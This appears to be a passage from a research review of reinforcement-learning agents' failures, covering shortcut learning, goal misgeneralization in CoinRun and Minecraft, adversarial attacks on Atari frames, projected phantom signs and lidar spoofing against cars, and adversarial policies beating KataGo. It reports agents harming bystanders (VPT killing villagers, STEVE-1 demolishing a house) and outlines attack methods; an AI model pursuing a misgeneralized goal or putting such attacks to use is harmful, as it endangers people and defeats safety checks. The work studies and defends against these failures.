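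Other recent work avoids either using images or naming channels by hand. Naderi and colleagues gave their Crafter agent a coded description of the scene instead of pixels, so their experiments can show how an agent values a diamond or a ripe plant, but not whether it would mistake a rock for one. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) studied an agent trained on a simple task using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the agent's network activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A number of these features were ones that people could interpret. None of this work repeats the search for imagined objects, so the coin and buzzsaw examples are still two hand-picked frames from one agent.

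## When a shortcut or a wrong goal looks like a misreading, 2019 to 2025

An agent can detect every object in front of it and still act on the wrong one. A self-driving car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may not have detected them, or it may have learned to brake in response to something else. Research on imitation learning, in which a network learns from recordings to predict an expert's actions, gives the clearest account of how an agent picks up a wrong cue.

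### A driver that waits for its own brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined driving networks. The first receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

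This happens because braking lasts longer than a single frame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording has 10,000 frames and the driver brakes 100 times, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will miss the first frame of each stop and brake for one frame too long at the end. It makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 frames, so it predicts the driver correctly 98% of the time. When the network drives the car itself, it will never brake, because the light comes on only after someone brakes and no human driver is there to brake first.

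The recording alone cannot expose this mistake. In the example, the driver brakes in 95% of the frames with the light on and about 1% of those with it off. Someone can expose the mistake with an intervention, setting the light by hand and watching the driver. Statisticians write the result as p(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when an experimenter has switched the light on. This is different from p(brake | light on), the probability of braking when the light happens to be on. A human driver ignores the light, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) are both 20%, the overall share of frames with braking. The network would brake when the experimenter switched the light on, even on an empty road.

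The network makes a policy error, since it would still wait for the light before braking even if it detected everyone on the road perfectly. It may also be bad at detecting pedestrians, because it could rely on the light instead of learning to detect them.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a number. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a driving network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. When it drove, it went only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied a lot, but the direction of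 the result fits the explanation.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers planted the misleading number themselves, but argues that a similar cue is common in practice, because a network that receives several past frames can often work out its own previous action and repeat it. Memory might have helped a CoinRun agent avoid the buzzsaw behind the enemy, but it can also lead an imitator to repeat its own actions.

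De Haan and colleagues propose repairing this with a series of interventions. For Pong, they compressed each picture into 30 numerical features and trained a single network that could play using any of the more than a billion subsets of them. They let it play with different subsets and used its scores to estimate which features mattered. The resulting policy played about as well as one that had never seen the printed number. When the researchers varied the features that the method had marked as irrelevant, the printed number changed but the ball and paddles stayed where they were. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls the problem common and tries to prevent it by using records of where people look.

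### Covering and removing parts of the road

Researchers don't know in advance whether a real driving network relies on a false cue, so they have to find out what it depends on. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny trained a network to predict steering from video. Before predicting, the network gives each region of the picture a weight, called attention, and these weights form a heat map. Kim and Canny grouped the most heavily weighted points into patches, blacked out one patch at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of driving videos, 62% and 58% of the patches had no real effect.

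Kim and Canny give a harmless explanation for many of these. The network may attend to bushes because road signs often stand there, but not use them to predict steering when it detects no sign. A bright patch on an attention map is therefore weak evidence of a phantom detection. However, blacking out one patch at a time can miss real causes. If the lane markings on both sides show where the road goes, covering either one may not change the predicted steering. The network also predicted only steering, so the study can't show what would have made it brake.

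Removing whole objects is a more direct way to study why a car stopped. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network to predict from about a second of video whether a human driver would go or stop. When it predicted "stop", they removed one car or pedestrian at a time, had the network fill in the gap, and ran the prediction again. They chose as the cause the object whose removal made "go" most likely, and compared it with the cause people had marked.

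| Why the driver stopped or swerved | Correct object, this method | Correct object, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| Crossing vehicle | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Parked vehicle | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 27.0% | 7.1% |

The method did far better than chance, but for pedestrians it picked the wrong object, or outlined the right one too loosely, about three times in four. The figures average over stricter and looser standards for how well the outlines must match, and only 84 test frames had pedestrians. According to Li and colleagues, some of the errors occurred because the network incorrectly predicted where the driver meant to go, and so picked a car that was not in the way.

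Groups of pedestrians are harder. If three people are crossing, removing one shouldn't change the driver's decision, because the driver would still stop for the other two. Yet the network gave every person in one such group a high score. Li and colleagues suspected that their way of filling the gap left by a removed person also blurred the neighbours, and when they painted each person out by hand instead, the scores fell. Even with better painting, no single object is to blame for a stop that has several sufficient causes. For example, a car waiting behind another at a red light would stay put even if the car in front vanished.

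Object removal would reveal the network that brakes in response to its brake light, because deleting the pedestrian would not change its behavior. The test would miss a network that mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist but still stopped.

### A coin in the wrong place

The best-known case of agents appearing to pursue the wrong goal comes from the game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

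Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". An agent that no longer acts capably has a capability failure instead.

An agent running right will collect some coins by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that moved right at random and sometimes jumped. The 3.63 percentage point difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

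Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Their agents ran into the visible coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's own method, which derives two candidate goals from the training levels and some unrewarded play in the new ones. A person then chooses between the two. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins and went back for one that the standard agent had left behind.

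None of these repairs shows what was wrong before, because an agent trained with varied coin positions could learn either to pursue coins it already detected or to detect coins where it had been missing them. Langosco and colleagues allow for both explanations, writing in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

### What the network registers

Langosco's group tried to choose between these explanations by looking inside the network with the attribution tools from the 2020 CoinRun study, but got no clear answer. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the work, reports that they also ran the network from the 2020 study on levels with moved coins. Although that network has a well-documented coin detector, it ignored the coin too.

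This looks like good evidence that a working coin detector does not make an agent pursue coins. But Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study, commented on the post and listed several reasons for caution. Hilton had no doubt that the agent's behaviour was best described as heading for the end of the level. The doubts concerned what the tools could show about the cause:

- The network from 2020 had trained on a version of the game with the speed squares in the corner. The altered levels came from a newer version without them, so more had changed than the coin's position.
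- The group had used the altered levels to choose which patterns to look at. A coin pattern could still have been there but have counted for too little to make the list.
- The example images for a pattern are the ones that activate it most strongly. Coins can appear in nearly all of them even if the pattern responds only slightly to coins.

Another limit is that the tools explained the value estimate, which does not choose the actions. Langosco and colleagues showed this with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the policy had matched the value estimate, the agent would have stopped there, but it walked through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the value function had learned "reach the wall", so a map of what raises the value would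 have wrongly explained the agent's movements.

The pattern in the network that responds to coins in ordinary levels might respond only weakly to a moved coin. If so, an experimenter could raise the response to its normal strength and let the network continue. If the agent then turned towards the coin, it had been failing to register it. If it still ran past, its policy would be giving coins no weight, and improving its detector would not help.

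The same study also shows how the two kinds of failure can occur together. In a maze game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect more than it could use, which suggests a wrong goal. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of what it was already carrying. The agent was pursuing phantom keys because of a wrong goal, and correcting only one of the two failures would leave an agent that still wasted time.

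In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is unclear whether "misread the gem as its target" and "learned to pursue yellow things" describe different facts about this network. Perception and goal are distinct only if some part of the network represents what an object is separately from what to do about it.

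### Pong without watching the ball

In Pong, researchers could rule out faulty detection. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, an ordinary image-based agent failed even to catch the ball.

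Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and choose actions through a decision tree that people can read. Agents of this kind learned the same shortcut, even though the list came from the game's memory and the ball's position was always correct. This is ground-truth substitution throughout training, and it shows that their shortcut is a policy error. The previous result alone could also have meant that the missing paddle confused the agent's vision.

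Based on this diagnosis, the researchers removed the distance to the opponent's paddle from the information the agent could use, which forced it to rely on the ball. A saliency map would not have revealed the problem, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, as it would for an agent that was playing properly.

*HackAtari* measured the effect in a version of Pong where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This is a better test than making the opponent invisible, because everything on the screen still looks normal. The paper also tested other small changes, most of which should make a game easier.

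| Game and change | Agent, usual game | Agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, usual game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

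The Pong agent's score fell by nearly 29 points against an opponent that had become easier to beat. The agent only fell to the level of the human players, who were bad at Pong to begin with, and the human scores come from as few as three players per game. The more important difference is that the human players' scores did not fall against the easier opponent.

A lower score in a changed game does not show why the agent failed, however, and the rows of the table probably have different explanations. Recolouring the cars in Freeway leaves the right moves unchanged, so the lower score there may well come from a perception error, as with the Breakout agents that failed when the bricks changed colour. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man uses familiar graphics, which suggests that the agent had memorised a route. In Kangaroo, even an agent trained without enemies scored nothing, so the unfamiliar scene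 can't be the whole explanation. *HackAtari* suggests that the usual agent had never learned to climb to the end of the level because it was not rewarded for doing so in training.

A later, larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested several types of agent on 17 games with one to four changes each. Every type did significantly worse overall on the changed games. Performance dropped least, by about 20%, for agents that worked from lists of objects. One image-based type, IMPALA, dropped more but stayed above human level on average.

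To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people who were not selected for gaming skill. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the usual and changed versions for 15 minutes each. People adapted far better than the agents did, which answers the objection that the changed games were simply harder. The comparison is a little unfair, since people bring a lifetime of experience with moving objects and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks were fixed. Agents with perfect object lists also did worse on the changed games, which shows that better detection would not have been enough.

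### The villager under the leaves

The most disputed case comes from VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image. With 250 million parameters, it is far larger than the Atari and CoinRun agents. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It begins almost every game by going to the nearest tree and punching the trunk until it has four logs.

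In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) suspected that VPT might recognise trees by cues that usually, but not always, accompany them. They found that VPT sometimes attacked villagers, the game's human-like characters, standing under leaves, but lost interest when the villagers ran away. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak tree with a villager in brown clothes and surrounded the villager with invisible blocks so that it couldn't leave. VPT went for this "villager-tree" in most episodes. In roughly 30% of them it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

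Like the CoinRun agent, VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same scene can have different outcomes. The researchers put a villager under leaves on each side of the agent and ran the scene roughly 100 times. The agent went left in about half the runs and right in about half. In a few runs it went past both villagers towards real trees, and in one it turned round and went away.

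In what they describe as a preliminary experiment, Jucys and colleagues tested a possible safeguard by blocking every attack to which VPT assigned a probability below 99%. In front of a real tree, that probability is often above 99.99%. With the threshold in place, the agent left the villager alone and stopped punching the air as it ran. It chopped down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but the threshold also made it useless for its task, because it got stuck trying to dig through grass when its attack probabilities were too low.

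### A wrong goal or a mistaken trunk?

Jucys and colleagues call VPT's attack on the villager a case of goal misgeneralization, but in the same sentence they explain that VPT mistakenly identifies the villager as a tree trunk. These are different diagnoses. If VPT took the villager for a trunk, it made a perception error while pursuing the intended goal, since players get wood by punching trunks.

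The case for calling VPT's behavior "goal misgeneralization" rests on how Langosco and colleagues define the term. Under their formal definition, an agent is pursuing a goal if its path is easier to explain that way than as the result of a simple fixed rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for its target's old position was pursuing a goal, and only a 7% probability for an agent that wandered at random. The calculation uses the path and the reward, not what the agent perceived. VPT qualifies by that standard because it walks up to the villager and skillfully lands 20 punches, even though it gets no wood.

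But the definition would then also cover an agent that chops wood flawlessly but sees poorly, so it is a poor guide to what needs repair. Several details suggest that perception was at least part of the problem. In one run, VPT attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping wood, and found nothing there. The researchers also examined the fifth layer of the network's image processor and found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. The layer finding is weak evidence, because they had reduced the layer's activity to three colours for a single picture, which could easily hide a difference that the network uses.

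The threshold experiment, however, is evidence that VPT did not fully mistake the villager for a trunk, because it was less confident about attacking the villager than about attacking a tree. The network responded to some difference, though perhaps only to an odd-looking trunk. If its internal estimate amounted to "probably a trunk, possibly a villager", then for anyone who minds killing villagers, attacking was a bad decision based on a reasonable estimate, which is a policy error. But nothing in VPT's reward penalized killing a villager, so training did not discourage the attack.

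When a tree is far away, VPT's saliency maps highlight its leaves more than its trunk. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the agent learned to walk up to leaves and punch whatever is underneath, which in ordinary play is nearly always wood. That would be a shortcut like the one in Pong, and the villager's brown clothes would be irrelevant.

Controlled changes to the scene could separate these explanations:

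| Change to the scene or network | If VPT mistakes the villager for a trunk | If leaves trigger the attack | If VPT registers the villager and attacks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress the villager in bright blue | Attack should stop | Attack continues | Attack continues |
| Keep the villager in place but remove the leaves | Attack may stop | Attack stops | Attack continues |
| Strengthen the network's own signal for a villager | Attack stops | Attack continues | Attack continues |

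The last row is the closest equivalent of ground-truth substitution in an end-to-end agent, and Jucys and colleagues have tried something similar. They recorded one layer's activity when VPT was in front of a tree, subtracted its activity in an empty field, and added three times the difference while VPT played. The agent punched empty air. When they subtracted the same amount instead, it failed to punch a tree right in front of it. An experimenter could record the activity for a villager in the open, subtract the activity for a bare trunk, and add the difference while VPT faces the villager under the leaves. Since Jucys and colleagues' edits also damaged the agent's other abilities, the experiment would need a control, such as adding a random pattern of the same size and checking that the attack continues.

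An experimenter can replay a recorded approach to a villager, change only the clothes, and compare VPT's probability of attacking frame by frame. This works because VPT always gives exactly the same probabilities for the same frames. Counting deaths instead would be slow, because one game takes about 15 minutes of processor time and 400 games would take 100 hours.

VPT mistaking the villager for a tree trunk fits the evidence so far better than a goal of attacking villagers, but the leaves could account for nearly all of it. The finding also comes from a single trained network, and Jucys and colleagues warn that retraining VPT from a different random start might produce an agent that treats the villager quite differently. They did find that STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT to follow written instructions, responded to "chop trees" by spending several minutes demolishing a village house.

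### Why the label matters

Each diagnosis calls for a different fix. If VPT mistakes villagers for trunks, training on more pictures of villagers in odd places could prevent the attacks. If it attacks whatever stands under leaves, it needs training where leaves and wood appear separately, just as the CoinRun agents needed levels where the coin was not at the end. If it recognizes the villager and attacks anyway, better vision would only help it find the villager sooner, and the fix is to penalize killing during training.

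The choice of safeguard can also depend on the diagnosis. The 99% threshold worked because VPT's confidence was lower for the villager than for a tree. An agent that has thoroughly learned a wrong goal may act on it with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would then let its worst actions through.

Langosco and colleagues argue that wrong goals may be more dangerous than lost capabilities, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one merely has accidents. VPT doesn't fit this contrast neatly, because if it did mistake the villager for a trunk, the death was an accident that still took the skill to land 20 well-aimed punches. Even so, better recognition of villagers would prevent that accident, whereas an agent whose goal ignores harm to villagers becomes more of a threat to them with every skill it gains.

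## Misperception caused on purpose, 2017 to 2025

When researchers replaced a tree trunk with a villager in Minecraft, they changed both the world and the picture VPT received, so it was hard to tell whether VPT had misread the picture or had the wrong goal. An attack on an agent's observation changes only the picture, so the right action stays the same. The experimenter can also compare the original and altered pictures, which crash investigators can rarely do.

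This kind of attack is the reverse of ground-truth substitution. The experimenter gives a false observation to an agent that normally acts well and measures how much worse it acts.

### Small changes to Atari frames

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, using three training methods. They then altered each frame just before the network received it. Changes of no more than 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut an agent's score by half or more.

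An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so one level is about 0.004 on this scale. The changes were about a quarter of one level and vanished when the researchers converted the frame to an ordinary image. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers inside the computer and could not get the same effect by altering the screen.

Huang and colleagues also tried large changes to a few pixels, which lowered scores even more. In Pong, the most damaging such change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. The agent had chosen a good move for the original frame, but with the fake ball added, it missed the real ball and lost the point.

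Both kinds of attack cause perception errors, since the same network acts well on the unaltered frame. The fake ball is easy to interpret as a phantom detection, but the invisible changes are harder to interpret that way because they are chosen to make the agent abandon its preferred action, whether or not the network mistakes one object for another.

Changes calculated using one network also harmed others trained on the same game, including those trained by a different method, though usually less. The weakness therefore does not come only from how one network was trained.

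### A false observation in an unchanged world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe such attacks mathematically as a state-adversarial decision process. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the reward that the agent can expect from a state s is

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) × Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

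where the sums are over all actions a and all possible next states s′, and

- ν(s) is the state that the adversary shows the agent in place of the true state s;
- π(a | ν(s)) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when it receives ν(s);
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′;
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step;
- γ is the discount on later rewards.

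The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of states close to the true state s, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. Without this limit, it could show the agent anything.

The false state ν(s) appears only in the policy π, while the environment's response p and the reward R depend on the true state. Any drop in expected reward under attack therefore comes entirely from the false observation.

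Suppose a cyclist is in a car's way, and the penalty is 1 for braking and 1,000 for a collision. The car brakes 99% of the time when it observes a cyclist and 1% of the time when it observes an empty road. When it observes the cyclist, its expected reward is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −11. If the adversary shows it an empty road and changes nothing else, its expected reward falls to 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1,000), or about −990.

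Other attacks do change the world. An adversary might make a robot heavier, which changes p, or play as an opponent in the same game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that "robust reinforcement learning" also refers to training against changes in p, so a robot that is "robust" in that sense may still be vulnerable to false observations.

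A policy that is optimal when observations are reliable can perform poorly under attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which an adversary misreports every state. The normally optimal policy earns no reward, while a random policy still earns some because it ignores its observations. They also prove that, under attack, there may be no single policy that does best from every state.

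### What training against attacks gained and cost

To make agents more robust, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty during training for changing the action probabilities when the observation changes slightly. They justify this with a proof that an attack can reduce the expected reward by at most α × D. Here D is the largest change in the action probabilities that the adversary can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

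α = 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward in one step, ignoring its sign)

With a typical discount of 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. But the expected reward can't fall by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the proof guarantees nothing unless D is below about 1%. The proof is a good reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that the penalty works comes from experiments.

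The table gives average rewards for three simulated robots, which receive numbers describing their bodies instead of images. The random noise had the same maximum size as the attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, random noise | Ordinary agent, strongest attack | Robust agent, no attack | Robust agent, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
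| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The robust humanoid lost only 8% of its reward under the strongest of five attacks, but the robust hopper still lost 60%. The simpler approach of attacking the agent during half of its training steps failed badly, leaving the humanoid with a reward of only 234 even without an attack.

In Pong, changes of at most one brightness level turned an ordinary agent's 21–0 wins into 21–0 defeats, while robust agents kept winning 21–0. In Bank Heist, a robust agent scored about 5% less than the ordinary agent without an attack (1,245 versus 1,308), but far more under attack (1,006 versus 56).

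Protection against one kind of change can also increase sensitivity to another. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that Atari agents trained against attacks were more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the picture. Shadows and glare often vary this way, so a high score against pixel attacks is weak evidence that a camera-based agent will perform well in poor lighting.

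### Pictures that cars treated as real objects

Someone at the roadside can change what a car's camera records, even without access to the car's computer. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested this on a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware and on the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance system. Both systems treated flat images shown for a fraction of a second as real.

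In one trial, the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road. A Tesla approaching on cruise control at 18 mph braked to 14 mph. They also measured how long an image had to last to be detected, by projecting stop signs onto a screen two metres in front of the car. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 0.416 seconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) reports that 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye system.

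The Tesla treated a projected pedestrian as real even when its sensors gave conflicting readings, according to Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*. It had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which might be expected to detect that the projection had no body. In their demonstration, a television screen on a campus road played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Depth sensors would help little in that case, because a real stop sign is also flat and the screen is a solid object.

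The rule for combining sensors therefore matters as much as the number of sensors. A rule like the one in the Williston car, which required the camera and radar to agree, would filter out a projected pedestrian but would also cause the car to miss more obstacles.

Attacks can also reveal which cue a detector uses. *bAdvertisement* (2022) found that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. The researchers then hid a speed-limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car, and the system read the sign as real. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes invisible pixel changes, which exploit a flaw in the network, from projected images, which exploit the network's intended function, since a sign detector is supposed to respond to things that look like signs.

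As a defense, Nassi's group trained a system to tell phantom signs from real ones. Four small networks check a detected sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their results. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real signs in the test, the system caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same job caught 97.6%. The images of real signs were taken while driving at night and the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

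Newer results suggest that the problem remains but varies from car to car. *PHANTOM* (2025) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test images on the road that form an illusion when seen from a particular angle. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the images caused a misclassification in every frame when the car was 7 to 8 metres away. In the evening and at night, they did so in 50% to 100% of frames at 4 to 7 metres. These rates don't measure crashes. A car at 50 mph covers 8 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so a misclassification at that distance may come too late to affect the car much.

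Security Boulevard, a security news site, describes a 2025 study of traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars, in a summary headed *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but the results did not generalise to others. An important reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. This should make a sign harder to hide, because one clear view is enough, but it could also make a false sign last longer.

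### Adding and removing objects in lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and measures distance by timing their return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds, for example, has hit something about 30 metres away. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor treats a false pulse as a genuine reflection, so another laser can add points where there is no object.

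*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes three results an attacker might achieve, and they call for different repairs:

| Attack | What the detector receives | Closest accidental fault | Where a repair could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a false obstacle | Points with no object behind them | Phantom detection | The sensor, or a check against other sensors |
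| Hide a real obstacle with laser pulses | Few or no points from the obstacle | Occlusion | The sensor, other sensors or memory |
| Build an object that detectors miss | Points from a real object | Missed detection | The detector |

A better detector would not reveal an obstacle hidden with a laser, just as it would not reveal one hidden behind another object. For the same reason, the removal attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) requires no knowledge of the car's detection software.

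Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), this makes it hard to insert a fake object of a chosen shape, but some removal attacks still work. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested removal attacks on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The tests took place at night on a private road, with a licensed driver at the controls and the vehicle travelling at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site.

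Earlier trials, too, took place under controlled conditions, at speeds and distances far from those of real driving. Sato and colleagues therefore also built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle, and designed a removal attack that can work on recent lidars with fingerprinting. This makes it harder to dismiss the threat as confined to the laboratory, but several more things must happen before a successful attack on a sensor causes a crash.

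*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists the conditions under which a hidden obstacle leads to a planning error and then a crash. The lidar must fail to detect the obstacle, and it must dominate the car's sensor fusion so that a camera detection cannot overrule it. The attack must also continue without much interruption while the car is close to the target. The attack's crash rate therefore cannot exceed its success rate measured at the lidar, and may be far lower.

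One proposed defence is for vehicles to share their scans. The cooperative perception study assumes that the laser equipment can affect only one lidar at a time, so a second vehicle's scan could reveal a false or missing obstacle. Sharing is less reliable against a specially shaped object, which can go undetected by several lidars at once.

### Go, where nothing is hidden

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, so its mistakes can't come from a bad camera or a hidden object.

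KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After they blocked this attack, a new adversary learned to draw KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

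| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

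For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the ring was captured. A safeguard that requested help whenever the program's confidence was low would have triggered too late.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

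### Defences that held until the next adversary

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

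In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group behind the work.

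| Defence | Won by a new adversary, at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 27% |
| Training on more of them, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The May 2024 version is not necessarily weaker than the December one, since it faced a stronger attack. The transformer was also a weaker player to begin with.

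The defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, trained with 26% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won with another variation on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to deal with, so KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

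Tseng and colleagues also found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then can't recapture because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search. KataGo had trained with the rule, but its network makes the same predictions for these positions whichever version of the rule applies.

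### Perception, evaluation or search

David Wu, KataGo's developer, edited positions to test what causes the misjudgement. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he reports that the misjudgement disappears when the ring is broken, even if the stones inside are still surrounded. Because this is a controlled change to the game itself, the result is good evidence that the ring is the trigger.

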